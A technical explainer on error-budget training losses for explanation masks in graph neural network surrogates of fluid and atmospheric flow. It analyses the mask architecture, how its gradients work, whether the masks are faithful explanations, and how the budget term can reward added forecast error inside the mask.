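# Error-budget losses for explanation masks, and whether such masks are faithful

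## What are explanation masks, error budgets and faithfulness?

An error-budget loss is a training objective that trains a neural network to mark the part of its input domain where most of its prediction error falls. Researchers then display the marked part, called a mask, beside the network's output as an explanation of it. *Interpretable A-posteriori Error Indication for Graph Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Barwey, Kim and Maulik, 2023) introduced the method for networks that forecast fluid flow through a channel. *FIGNN* (Raut, Maulik and Barwey, 2025) gave each forecast variable its own mask and added a second test case, a simplified model of the global atmosphere. Both papers treat the mask as a map of error and as an explanation of how the model works, but it is an open question whether one mask can be both.

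### A surrogate for flow over a step

Engineers usually use simulations to predict how air or water will move through a device. They divide the space into a mesh of small cells, and a program called a solver uses the equations of motion to compute the velocity in every cell, one short time step after another. This takes a lot of computing, so a trained network called a surrogate can replace the simulation. The surrogate learns from the solver's past runs to predict a later state of the flow directly from an earlier one. Pfaff, Fortunato and colleagues (2020) reported in *Learning Mesh-Based Simulation with Graph Networks* that their surrogate ran ten to a hundred times faster than the simulation that supplied its training data.

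Trained forecast models of this general type are already in daily use. According to NOAA's *Change Log*, the US weather agency put one built on Google DeepMind's GraphCast into operation in December 2025, and it forecasts hurricane tracks better than the agency's conventional global model. The surrogates that carry budget masks are graph neural networks, and so is GraphCast, according to its description in the Registry of Open Data on AWS.

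The recurring example in the budget-mask papers is the backward-facing step. Fluid enters a channel from the left and reaches a sudden drop in the floor. The stream cannot follow the corner, so it separates from the wall and passes over a pocket of recirculating fluid behind the step. Farther downstream it meets the floor again, which engineers call reattachment. The pocket sheds vortices that drift downstream, and the reattachment point moves back and forth with them.

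Barwey and colleagues simulated this flow in two dimensions at twenty Reynolds numbers between about 26,000 and 46,000. The Reynolds number is the flow speed times the step height, divided by the viscosity; at high values the flow is unsteady and hard to predict. They trained on ten runs and tested on the other ten. Each run produced 419 snapshots, 0.0001 seconds apart, and each snapshot contains the streamwise and vertical velocities in each of 20,540 cells.

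A graph neural network updates each node using information from the nodes it shares an edge with, called its neighbours. Here each mesh cell is a node, and an edge joins two nodes if their cells share a face. The network first turns the two velocities at each node into a longer list of numbers. In each round of message passing, small trained networks combine the information at a node with information from its neighbours. After one round a node has information from its immediate neighbours, and after two rounds it also has information from their neighbours. Some designs also pass messages across coarser versions of the mesh so that information travels further. A last step turns the long lists back into velocities. The forecast for a single cell can therefore depend on velocities a good distance away.

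The network outputs the change in velocity over one time step, which the program adds to the current velocity. *Physics-Informed Coarsening for Multigrid Graph Neural Surrogates* (2026), a paper on surrogates for deforming solids, describes this as common practice and credits it with steadier long forecasts. In a forecast of many steps, called a rollout, each prediction becomes the next input, so early errors affect all later predictions.

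Barwey and colleagues made the task hard on purpose. One step of their network covers a hundred steps of the solver, and the network receives no pressure data, although pressure differences help to drive the flow. "Error" throughout means a departure from what the solver computed, which may itself differ from what real water would do. Barwey, Shankar and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of two-dimensional simulation in an earlier study, *Multiscale Graph Neural Network Autoencoders for Interpretable Scientific Machine Learning*, and acknowledged that it is not entirely physical. They wanted flow patterns complicated enough to test a network.

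### The mask and the budget

Barwey and colleagues first train a baseline surrogate in the ordinary way and freeze its weights. They attach a mask module, a set of new trainable layers that select some of the nodes, process them further and feed the result back into the forecast. The baseline and module together form the augmented model, whose forecast can differ from the baseline's.

The mask has a 1 on every node that the module selected for this input and a 0 on every other node. Plotted on the mesh, it appears as patches of marked cells, which move as the flow changes because the selection depends on the current velocities. The user sets the patches' total size in advance through the reduction factor (RF), the number of nodes divided by the number selected. An RF of 16 keeps one node in sixteen, or about 1,280 of the 20,540 nodes for the step flow.

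Error enters as squared error. Suppose the forecast for one node misses the streamwise velocity by 0.3 and the vertical velocity by 0.1. The squared error at that node is 0.09 plus 0.01, or 0.10. Squaring gives large misses extra weight (a miss twice as big counts four times as much), so a small number of bad nodes can account for most of the total. The budget is the share of that total which falls on the masked nodes. Take a strip of ten nodes running past the step, with invented errors, and a mask on nodes 4 and 5:

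| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The errors add up to 10 and the two masked nodes account for 6, so the budget is 0.6. A mask on nodes 5 and 6 would have a budget of 0.37. Two nodes picked at random would have a budget of 0.2 on average, since they are a fifth of the strip. By the same reasoning, a random mask at RF 16 would hold about 6% of the error, which is the figure to compare a reported budget with.

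The budget is a share of the error, so it doesn't measure how good the forecast is. If every error in the table were a hundred times larger, the budget would still be 0.6. That is also the highest budget any two-node mask could reach on this strip, because the remaining error is spread over the other eight nodes. A low budget can therefore mean either that the mask is in the wrong place or just that the error is too spread out for a mask of that size to cover.

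To obtain high budgets, Barwey and colleagues add a budget term to the training loss, which otherwise rewards only accurate forecasts. During training, the solver's next snapshot is available, so the program can compute the errors and the budget exactly. In use, there is no next snapshot, and the augmented model produces its mask from the current flow alone. The mask's practical value is as a warning of forecast errors before anyone can measure them.

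### Error tagging in simulation codes

Marking cells by their expected error is much older than neural surrogates. A solver becomes more accurate on a finer mesh, but a fine mesh everywhere takes a lot of computation, and much of the domain may not need it. *Local Adaptive Mesh Refinement for Shock Hydrodynamics* (Berger and Colella, 1989) describes a program that places the fine mesh automatically. At regular intervals, the program advances the flow twice from the same starting point, once by two ordinary steps on the existing grid and once by a single double-length step on a grid with cells twice as wide. Where the flow is smooth, the difference between the two results is proportional to the solver's local error. The program flags every cell where the difference exceeds a tolerance, along with a margin of cells around those, and covers them all with finer grids.

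In a simulation of a shock wave reflecting off a slanted surface, the finest grids covered about a tenth of the domain, and Berger and Colella estimated that a uniformly fine grid would have needed about eight times the computing. A known weakness of the flags was that the two answers always disagree near a shock, so the procedure refines the mesh there even when the solver is already handling the shock well enough. They sometimes overrode it using their own knowledge of the problem. Unnecessary flags did little harm, because a flag was only an instruction to do more computing in one place, and nobody had to believe that it explained how the solver had reached its answer.

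Barwey and colleagues name this practice as their inspiration and wanted an equivalent for a black-box network. They could not apply it directly because it depends on knowing how fast the solver's error shrinks as the cells get smaller, and a trained network comes with no such rate. Instead, they had the network learn the tags from data. In the earlier study, Barwey, Shankar and colleagues had already trained a network to compress a snapshot of the step flow into a few selected nodes and rebuild the snapshot from them. They plotted the selected nodes as "masked fields", which had no connection to an error budget. The 2023 forecasting paper reused the selection step and added the budget term.

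Other researchers have since used error tagging without the budget. *Error-Driven Graph Augmentation for Mesh-Based PDE Surrogates*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a surrogate that predicts both the flow and its own error at each node. It then uses these errors to choose which nodes get additional long-range edges, much as a refinement code chooses where to add cells.

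### Faithful, plausible and post-hoc explanations

Once someone presents a mask as an explanation, a different standard applies to it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that they found other researchers often confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning in reaching its output. A mask over a mesh is faithful if the forecast depends on the marked nodes in the way the mask suggests.

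An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both, and Jacovi and Goldberg think plausible but unfaithful explanations may be the most dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and wrongly assumes the explanation shows how the model reached it.

Their second example, a hypothetical one, closely resembles budget masks. A system highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers, but it picks meaningful words at random when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. People who use this system will make better decisions because they will learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation. The highlighting still has nothing to do with how the model produced the answer. An explanation can therefore be useful because it helps people tell when a model is wrong,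 and still be entirely unfaithful.

The budget-mask papers cite agreement with expert expectations as evidence for their masks. In the step flow, the masks tend to highlight the recirculating pocket and the vortices it sheds, where a specialist would expect the difficult physics to be, and Raut and colleagues count this in the masks' favour. By the definitions above, this agreement shows that the masks are plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and want faithfulness to be judged by degree rather than as a yes-or-no question.

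Explanations also differ in when they are produced. Post-hoc methods explain a model that has already been trained. GNNExplainer, for instance, takes a trained graph network and extracts the nodes and edges that seem to matter for a given prediction. Such methods often contradict one another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six of them in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model, so that the same computation produces both the forecast and the explanation. Raut and colleagues regard this as a reason to trust their masks, while Jacovi and Goldberg hold that built-in explanations need the same testing as any other.

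A budget mask can be a built-in or a post-hoc explanation, depending on which model it is used to explain. The mask module is part of the augmented model and shapes its forecast, so the mask is built in for that model. It is a post-hoc explanation of the baseline, which was complete before the module existed.

### Two claims about one mask

The papers claim that the budget mask marks where the forecast will be wrong and also shows what the forecast is based on. In arguing for built-in masks, Raut and colleagues write that a single pass through the model gives both the forecast and a compact picture of "the regions driving that forecast". They add that the mask also serves as an error indicator, and seem to assume that the two functions naturally go together.

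They may not. The worst forecasts may be for the cells just behind the step, and those forecasts may depend heavily on the speed of the stream arriving from upstream, where the network makes hardly any error. A mask with a high budget would then mark the cells behind the step and leave out the incoming stream. This would help an engineer decide where to refine the mesh, but it would mislead one who wanted to know which measurements the model depends on. Both papers use the solver's next snapshot to check that the masks mark where the forecast error is. Checking that the masks also mark what the forecast depends on would take an experiment on the model itself, such as altering the velocities at the marked nodes and measuring how much the forecast changes, and neither paper reports one.

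## How does the model choose its mask?

A budget-mask model scores every node using a list of trained numbers called the projection vector, p, and keeps the highest-scoring nodes as the mask. In the step-flow model of Barwey and colleagues, p has 128 entries. The rest of the network, more than three million parameters, either prepares the features used for scoring or processes the nodes after the mask is chosen.

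### One forward pass

A small network called the encoder turns the two velocities at each node into 128 numbers, the node's features. A similar network encodes each edge from the distance and direction between its two nodes.

The features then go through the first of the baseline's two message-passing layers. For every edge, a small network combines the edge's features with those of the two nodes it connects. The layer averages the results over each node's incoming edges, and another small network uses the average to update the node. The layer also does this on coarser versions of the mesh, which it makes by laying a grid of boxes over the domain and averaging the nodes in each box. A node's score therefore depends on its surroundings as well as its own features.

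The mask module sits between the two message-passing layers. It scores all the nodes, keeps the K highest-scoring ones, and discards the rest, along with every edge that doesn't join two kept nodes. The reduction factor sets K. A trainable message-passing layer then runs on the remaining nodes and edges. Separate patches of kept nodes have no edges between them, so information can pass between patches only through the coarse grids. The module then writes its results back to the positions of the kept nodes and fills all other positions with zeros.

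A skip connection, also called a residual connection, carries the baseline's features for every node around the module, and the model adds the module's output to them. The output is zero for unmasked nodes, so only the masked nodes' features change at this step. The baseline's second message-passing layer then spreads these changes to nearby nodes, and the decoder, another small network, turns each node's features into a predicted change in velocity.

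### Scoring and ranking the nodes

For a node i with features $x_i$, the score is

$$y_i=\sigma\left(\frac{x_i\cdot p}{\lVert p\rVert}\right)$$

The dot means that the program multiplies each feature by the matching entry of p and adds up the products. It then divides the sum by the length of p to get the node's projection, which is how far its features reach in the direction of p. The function σ squeezes the projection into a fixed range. Barwey and colleagues use the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which gives values between −1 and 1. A larger projection always gives a larger tanh, so this step doesn't change the ranking, but it does matter during training.

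This invented example has six nodes, two features per node instead of 128, K = 2, and p = (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Node | Features | Projection | Score (tanh) | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 5 | (−1, −1) | −1.4 | −0.89 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.66 | 1 |

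The mask contains nodes 2 and 6. Node 4 has the largest features, but they point partly away from p, so it ranks fourth. Node 5 comes last because its projection is negative, even though it is the farthest from zero. Ranking by signed projection is a design choice. *Learning Graph Pooling and Hybrid Convolutional Operations for Text Representations* (2019) describes an earlier version of the layer that ranks nodes by the absolute value of their projections, which would put node 5 first.

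The ranking compares nodes only with other nodes in the same snapshot, so the model marks K nodes whether the forecast is good everywhere or bad everywhere. A node can drop out of the mask just because other nodes moved above it in the ranking. The vector p is fixed after training, so the mask changes between snapshots only because the features change.

The frozen baseline also limits what the mask can learn. It includes the encoder and the first message-passing layer, so training can change only p, not the features that p scores. The mask can therefore follow the forecast error only as far as a single direction in the baseline's feature space separates the difficult nodes from the easy ones. The baseline's features were not designed for this, and how well they separate the nodes is an empirical question.

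### From the autoencoder to one mask per variable

Gao and Ji (2019) developed this selection layer in *Graph U-Nets* for very different graphs, including citation networks in which each node is a document. Image networks often shrink a picture by merging blocks of neighbouring pixels, an operation called pooling. A general graph has no regular blocks to merge, so Gao and Ji ranked the nodes and kept the top K. Their network shrinks a graph in several stages and then expands it again. At each expansion, it returns the kept nodes to their old positions and fills the other positions with zeros, while skip connections carry over the features from before the shrinking.

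They noticed that dropping nodes can leave a kept node with no neighbours to exchange messages with. To fix this, they joined kept nodes that had been up to two edges apart in the original graph. Barwey and colleagues keep only the original edges and rely on the coarse grids for longer connections.

In 2023, Barwey, Shankar and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the step flow that used the same selection layer but had no skip connections between its two halves. The decoder's only information about the velocities was the features at the kept nodes. All other nodes started at zero, and message passing had to fill in the rest of the flow. A mask from this autoencoder therefore shows where the network stored everything it used to rebuild the snapshot.

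In Barwey, Shankar and colleagues' tests at RF 16, however, each kept node had 32 features in place of the original two velocities, so a sixteenth of the nodes held as many numbers as the whole snapshot. They acknowledge that this is not real compression. The model also ran message passing before selecting nodes, so a kept node's features could contain information about places outside the mask.

For forecasting, Barwey and colleagues moved the selection onto a side branch of a trained network. This lets an engineer add the module to an existing surrogate without retraining the surrogate. But the baseline's features bypass the module and reach the decoder whichever nodes it selects, so the kept nodes no longer hold everything the forecast depends on.

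A single mask has to be a compromise between the forecast variables, because the streamwise velocity may be hardest to predict in one part of the flow and the vertical velocity in another. In FIGNN, Raut and colleagues therefore gave each variable its own branch, with its own projection vector and message-passing layers. The step-flow model has two branches. The atmosphere model has four, for temperature, humidity and two wind components at the 500-hectopascal pressure level, which has roughly half the atmosphere's mass below it.

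Each branch in FIGNN goes through these steps:

1. It scores the features that come out of the baseline's message-passing block and keeps the K highest-scoring nodes.
2. It runs trainable message passing on the kept nodes.
3. It writes the results back, with zeros elsewhere, and adds the features from the bypass.
4. It runs a second stack of trainable message-passing layers on the full graph.
5. It sends the result through the baseline's frozen decoder, which predicts every variable, and keeps only the prediction for its own variable.

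The model then puts the separate predictions together into one forecast.

The "temperature mask" is the set of nodes selected in the branch that forecasts temperature. All the branches score the same features, in which the baseline has already mixed the variables together, so a node can enter the temperature mask because of the wind there.

The single-mask model also has no counterpart to the fourth step. Its trainable layers work only on kept nodes, and any effect elsewhere has to spread from them. In FIGNN, the second stack can alter the features of any node, masked or not, so a trained FIGNN could in principle improve on the baseline's forecast without using its masks.

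### Parameters and running cost

The step-flow baseline of Barwey and colleagues has 2.41 million parameters, and the mask module adds 1.16 million. Almost all of these are in the module's message-passing layer, and only the 128 entries of p are used to choose nodes.

FIGNN grows much faster because it repeats its branch for every variable. Raut and colleagues report 1.97 million parameters for the baseline, 7,270,656 for FIGNN on the step flow, and 14,541,312 for FIGNN on the atmosphere. The FIGNN counts are exactly two and four times 3,635,328, and the step flow has two variables while the atmosphere has four, so the counts probably include only the trainable branches. With the frozen baseline added, the full models would have about 9.2 million and 16.5 million parameters.

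The two papers disagree about how much the extra layers add to the runtime. Barwey and colleagues measured roughly twice the baseline's runtime per forecast. Raut and colleagues write that their design keeps the runtime "identical to the frozen baseline", but they give no timings. The claim cannot be literally true, because FIGNN performs all the baseline's message passing, then runs several more stacks of layers, including one per variable on the full graph, and runs the decoder once for every branch. From the surrounding argument, they seem to mean that FIGNN avoids the separate optimisation many post-hoc explainers run for each prediction, since its masks come out of the same forward pass as the forecast. FIGNN is probably still slower than the single-mask model, particularly with four variables.

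Doubling a surrogate's computation is usually acceptable because the simulation it replaces is so much slower. Training the module is also fairly quick. Barwey and colleagues report 90.2 seconds for one pass through the training data on eight graphics processors, compared with 106.4 seconds for the baseline. The augmented model is larger, but the program doesn't have to compute updates for the frozen weights.

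### Frozen weights and a changed forecast

Freezing the baseline keeps its weights constant, but the mask module can still change the forecast by changing the inputs to the baseline's layers. For example, a decoder with a single weight of 2 predicts 6 when it receives the feature 3. If the mask module adds 0.5 to the feature, the same decoder predicts 7.

The measured errors confirm that this happens. When Barwey and colleagues trained the module without the budget term, the augmented model made smaller errors than the baseline, as expected from a network with extra trainable layers. Adding the budget term raised the errors again. The errors could not have changed in these ways if the module only described the baseline's behavior without affecting the predictions.

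The papers' wording tends to obscure this point. Raut and colleagues write that FIGNN supplies its masks "without altering the predictive core", which is true of the weights but could easily be misread to mean that the forecast doesn't change either. The first version of the single-mask paper, Barwey and Maulik's *Interpretable Fine-Tuning for Graph Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2023), used the plainer name "fine-tuning", the usual term for further training that changes how a finished model behaves. Later versions call the procedure "interpretability enhancement".

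The difference matters because the budget is a share of the augmented model's error. An engineer who uses the mask with the baseline's forecasts is therefore seeing where a different model errs. The two models may well err in similar places, since they share most of their layers, but their errors can diverge more in a rollout. A simple check is to measure how much of the baseline's error falls inside the mask, which requires only the two forecasts and the solver's next snapshot.

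### How training moves the mask

Gradient-based training computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. This works badly for a choice between keeping a node and dropping it.

In the six-node example, changing p from (3, 4) to (3.1, 4) alters every projection slightly, but nodes 2 and 6 still rank highest. The module keeps the same nodes with the same features, so the forecast and the loss don't change, and the gradient with respect to p is zero. If p turns further, to (4, 3), the projection of node 4 rises to 1.0 while that of node 6 falls to 0.6, and node 4 replaces node 6 in the mask. The switch happens abruptly, when the two entries of p are equal. The loss is therefore a step function of p, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

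Gao and Ji solved this by multiplying each kept node's features by its score, which they call a gate. They compute the scores by applying a sigmoid to the projections, which gives values between 0 and 1, while the software Barwey and colleagues used defaults to tanh. With the tanh scores from the table, the module passes on (0.76, 0.38) for node 2 instead of (1, 0.5), and (0, 0.66) for node 6 instead of (0, 1). A small change in p now changes these numbers, and therefore the forecast and the loss. Gao and Ji state that p cannot be learned by gradients without the gate. *Learning Graph Pooling and Hybrid Convolutional Operations for Text Representations* gives the same reason for using it, which is that p would otherwise contribute only a list of which nodes to keep.

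Writing $g_i=y_i x_i$ for the gated features of a kept node and L for the loss, the gradient that reaches p through the gate is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{mask}}\left(x_i\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_i}\right)\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial p}$$

The term in brackets measures whether strengthening node i's features would raise or lower the loss. If it would lower the loss, training turns p towards those features; otherwise, it turns p away from them. The sum includes only nodes already in the mask, so the gradient contains no information about whether a dropped node would have been a better choice.

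Dropped nodes enter the mask indirectly. Suppose that strengthening node 2 would lower the loss and strengthening node 6 would raise it. Training then turns p towards (1, 0.5) and away from (0, 1), which increases its first entry relative to its second. After enough steps the first entry exceeds the second, and node 4 replaces node 6. The program never compared a forecast that used node 4 with one that used node 6; node 4 entered because its features happen to lie in the direction p was turning. Once in the mask, node 4 also contributes to the gradient, and p may turn back if node 4 raises the loss.

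The budget term also acts on p only through the gate and the forecast, because the mask enters the budget as zeros and ones, which a tiny change in p does not alter. This is a fairly indirect way to teach a model where its errors are. The method can still work, but there is no guarantee that training finds either the K nodes with the most error or the K nodes that would help the forecast most.

Because of the gate, kept nodes also differ in how much of their features they pass on. A node with a score of 0.95 passes on nearly all of its features and one with a score of 0.05 passes on almost nothing, yet both appear as a 1 in the plotted mask. Plotting the scores would show the difference.

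### A missing step in FIGNN's equations

Barwey and colleagues print the scoring formula without the multiplication, but their model probably performs it. They built the model with PyTorch Geometric, a software library for graph networks, and kept its default settings for the selection layer. The library's published code, *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.pool.topk_pool*, multiplies the features of each kept node by the node's score.

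One of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They trained a second model with tanh replaced by ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Both functions rank positive projections identically, so if the score only ranked nodes, the replacement should hardly matter. But the ReLU model had a higher loss, and its mask lost some patches far downstream while keeping the main ones near the step. This is weak evidence by itself, because two training runs can differ for other reasons.

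The case of FIGNN is less certain. Raut and colleagues describe their model in more detail, equation by equation. They compute a score for each node, select the highest-scoring nodes, and pass those nodes' unmodified features to the next layer. The scores do not appear again. By contrast, *Enhancing Graph U-Nets for Mesh-Agnostic Spatio-Temporal Flow Prediction* (2024), which uses the same selection layer for flow forecasts, lists the multiplication as a separate line of its algorithm. Raut and colleagues also omit the division by the length of p from one equation but include it in a figure. This discrepancy does not affect the ranking or the argument here.

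If the program followed the printed equations exactly, the projection vectors would receive no gradient from either part of the loss. They would keep their random initial values unless the program used a substitute for the missing gradient, and the paper describes none. Since the features they score are also frozen, each mask would be fixed by chance before training began. The other trainable layers would still learn, and the forecasts could still improve.

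Such a failure might be hard to notice because neighbouring nodes in a smooth flow have similar features, so even a random vector would probably select connected patches that move with the vortices. A rising budget would not rule out the failure either, because the trainable layers can change where the errors fall while the mask stays the same.

More likely, the multiplication is in the program but missing from the write-up. Raut and colleagues cite Gao and Ji for the layer and describe it as differentiable, so gradients can pass through it. Raut's co-authors, Maulik and Barwey, had already explained in the autoencoder paper that the gate makes p trainable. The results Raut and colleagues report also fit with p being trained. As they lower the weight on the budget term, the atmospheric masks change from scattered single nodes to long bands that follow features such as the mid-latitude jet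 stream. If p were untrained, the masks could differ between runs only because of its random starting values, and such an orderly progression would be luck.

The main text of the FIGNN paper doesn't link to the code, so readers can't use it to settle the question. Raut and colleagues could do so by comparing the projection vectors before and after training. Anyone who rebuilds FIGNN from the published equations needs to add the multiplication, or training will not affect the masks.

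## What does the budget term reward?

The budget term rewards a higher share of error inside the mask, however the model achieves it. Moving the mask to where the forecast is bad raises the share, but so does making the forecast worse where the mask already is. The accuracy part of the loss discourages the second option only if the coefficient λ is small enough. For the step flow, the limit is roughly 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and two of the three positive values of λ in the original experiments are well above it.

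### The loss and three ways to lower it

Barwey, Kim and Maulik (2024), in *Interpretable Fine-Tuning and Error Indication for Graph Neural Network Surrogate Models*, a version of their step-flow paper under a different title, train the mask module on the loss

$$L+\frac{\lambda}{B}$$

Here L is the mean squared error of the augmented model's one-step forecast, averaged over all nodes and both velocity components. B is the budget, the share of that error that falls on the masked nodes. The user chooses λ before training. With λ = 0, the module learns only to improve the forecast.

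Training minimizes the loss, so to reward a larger budget B, the loss uses the inverse, 1/B, which falls as B rises. This term equals 1 when the mask holds all the error and 16 when it holds a sixteenth. It also falls much faster at low budgets. Raising B from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers it by 5, while raising B from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers it by only 0.33.

The program handles eight snapshots at a time and averages their budgets before taking the inverse. If seven snapshots have a budget of 0.9 and one has 0.1, the average is 0.8 and its inverse is 1.25. Inverting each budget first would give an average of 2.2, mostly because of the one bad snapshot. Averaging first keeps a single poor mask from dominating a training step.

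For a given snapshot, the model can raise B in three ways. Take the ten-node strip from the first section, whose squared errors add up to 10, and start with the mask on nodes 5 and 6, where the budget is 0.37. Each of the other rows reaches a budget of 0.60:

| | Error inside mask | Error outside mask | Total error | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.7 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 0.37 |
| Move the mask to nodes 4 and 5 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 0.60 |
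| Reduce the error outside the mask | 3.7 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 0.60 |
| Increase the error inside the mask | 9.5 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 0.60 |

The first change improves the mask without changing the forecast, and the second improves the forecast. The third makes the forecast worse, and its mask is accurate only because the model now produces errors in the area the mask covers. The budget term has the same value in all three cases, so only L distinguishes them.

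An engineer who wants a warning of forecast errors presumably hopes for the first change, but the budget term can't produce it directly because its gradient treats the mask as fixed. The mask changes only through Gao and Ji's gate, as a side effect of updates meant to change the model's errors.

The single-mask model's design makes the third change easier than the second. The module writes only to the masked nodes, so it can't easily reduce the error far from the mask, but it directly controls the features of the nodes where a larger error would raise the budget.

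### The cost of an error inside and outside the mask

Neither paper derives when making the forecast worse lowers the loss, but a short calculation gives an estimate. It uses one snapshot and holds the mask fixed, as the gradient computation does. It also assumes that the model can change the error inside the mask separately from the error outside it.

Write a for the part of L that comes from masked nodes and b for the part that comes from the others. Then L = a + b and B = a/(a + b), so 1/B = 1 + b/a, and the loss becomes

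$$a+b+\lambda+\frac{\lambda b}{a}$$

The derivatives with respect to a and b are the rates at which the loss changes as each kind of error grows:

$$\text{inside: }\;1-\frac{\lambda b}{a^2}=1-\frac{\lambda(1-B)}{B^2L}\qquad\qquad\text{outside: }\;1+\frac{\lambda}{a}=1+\frac{\lambda}{BL}$$

With plain mean squared error, both rates would be 1, so they act as weights on the two kinds of error. The outside weight is above 1 and the inside weight is below 1, except when the mask holds all the error. If the inside weight is negative, a larger error inside the mask lowers the loss.

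The baseline of Barwey and colleagues finished training with L = 2.46 × 10⁻⁴. They standardised the velocities, so this corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.6% of a standard deviation. For B, 0.5 is a reasonable value, close to the budgets they measured at their mildest settings. The two parts a and b are then equal, at 1.23 × 10⁻⁴ each, and the weights at the tested values of λ are:

| λ | Weight inside | Weight outside | Masked error a at which the loss is lowest |
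|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.19 | 1.81 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻³ | −7.1 | 9.1 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻² | −80 | 82 | 11 × 10⁻⁴ |

The inside weight reaches zero at λ = B²L/(1 − B), which is 1.23 × 10⁻⁴ here. At λ = 10⁻⁴, adding error to the masked nodes still raises the loss, but less than a fifth as fast as it would under plain squared error. At λ = 10⁻³, adding error lowers the loss seven times as fast as it would raise a plain squared-error loss.

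The last column comes from setting the inside weight to zero while holding the outside error at its starting value, which gives a = √(λb). Raising the masked error lowers the loss only until it reaches this value. At λ = 10⁻³, this is almost three times the starting masked error. The total error has then nearly doubled, and the budget has risen from 0.5 to 0.74. At λ = 10⁻², the total error is five times the baseline's and the budget is 0.90.

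The table shows the direction and strength of the incentive, but it does not predict the measured errors, because a real network may not be able to follow the incentive. Neighbouring nodes share information, so adding error inside the mask will also add some outside it, where the loss penalizes error heavily. The outside error and the mask will also change during training.

For any λ and any budget, the weights average 1 if each counts in proportion to its share of the error. At λ = 10⁻⁴, for instance, half the error has a weight of 0.19 and half has 1.81. Raising every error in the snapshot by the same percentage therefore increases the loss by exactly as much as it would under plain squared error, because the budget doesn't change. The budget term only makes errors count less in some places and more in others.

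This also matters below the limit. A network has limited capacity, so training trades accuracy on some nodes for accuracy on others. With weights of 0.19 inside the mask and 1.81 outside, removing one unit of error outside lowers the loss even if it adds up to nine units inside. The masked nodes then end up with more error than they otherwise would, although adding error to them doesn't lower the loss by itself.

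### When the incentive is strongest

The limit on λ depends heavily on the budget. A mask at RF 16 that is no better than random holds about 6% of the error, which lowers the limit to only 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. At λ = 10⁻⁴, such a mask would have an inside weight of −97 and an outside weight of 7.5. So if training begins with a poor mask, even the smallest λ in the experiments strongly rewards inflated errors at first. This incentive fades with a good mask, since the limit rises to 2.0 × 10⁻³ at a budget of 0.9.

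The incentive also depends on L, because only the ratio of λ to L appears in the weights. Somewhat perversely, it grows as the forecast improves. With B = 0.5 and λ = 10⁻⁴, the inside weight turns negative once L falls below 2 × 10⁻⁴. That is less than a fifth below the baseline's error, and the module without a budget term makes smaller errors than the baseline. The budget term may therefore prevent part of the improvement that the extra layers could bring.

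A value of λ that works on one data set is a poor guide to the value needed for another, because the budget is a pure ratio, whereas L depends on the units of the data and on how hard they are to predict. If an engineer measured velocity in centimetres per second instead of metres per second and did not standardise it, L would become 10,000 times larger and the same λ would have almost no effect.

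The inside weight also varies between snapshots in one data set. For a batch, B² in that weight becomes the square of the average budget, while L and 1 − B belong to the individual snapshot. At λ = 10⁻⁴, a snapshot with half the average error has an inside weight of −0.6, compared with 0.19 for the average snapshot, so the budget term rewards errors most strongly in the forecasts that least need a warning. This probably affects the slower flows. Barwey and colleagues found that the baseline's errors grow above a Reynolds number of about 35,000, even relative to the inlet speed, so the snapshots below that number tend to be the easy ones.

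### Signs of moved errors in the published results

Some published observations fit this account. Barwey and colleagues report that a higher λ brings a higher budget and a less accurate forecast, and they describe the masks for λ = 10⁻⁴ to λ = 10⁻² as "largely similar". If the mask stays about where it was while its share of the error rises, the errors must have changed. If the total error also rises, the change can't mainly be a drop in error outside the mask. That leaves an increase in error inside the mask, which is the third row of changes in the strip example.

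The inference is not conclusive. The masks look similar, but only by eye and in one snapshot, and the error may be so concentrated that moving a few dozen nodes noticeably changes the budget. The comparison also can't distinguish a model that increases the error at the masked nodes from one that merely stops reducing it. The module without a budget term (λ = 0) improves on the baseline, so either model would have a higher total error than it does.

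Neither paper compares the augmented model's errors with the frozen baseline's node by node, which would distinguish these cases. If the augmented model's errors at the masked nodes are larger than the baseline's, the module has added error there. If they lie between the baseline's errors and those of the λ = 0 model, the module has only left errors there uncorrected. If the mask captures as much of the baseline's error as of the augmented model's, the masked nodes were already difficult for the baseline.

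Barwey and colleagues write that the regularisation encourages errors to be contained in the selected nodes, and that the plotted error fields show error localising towards the mask. On that description, training moves error into the mask at least as much as it moves the mask to where the error already was. They treat the loss of accuracy as a trade-off for a more useful mask. But if some of that loss is error added inside the mask, the mask partly marks error that its own training created, and that part gives an engineer no information about the surrogate before that training.

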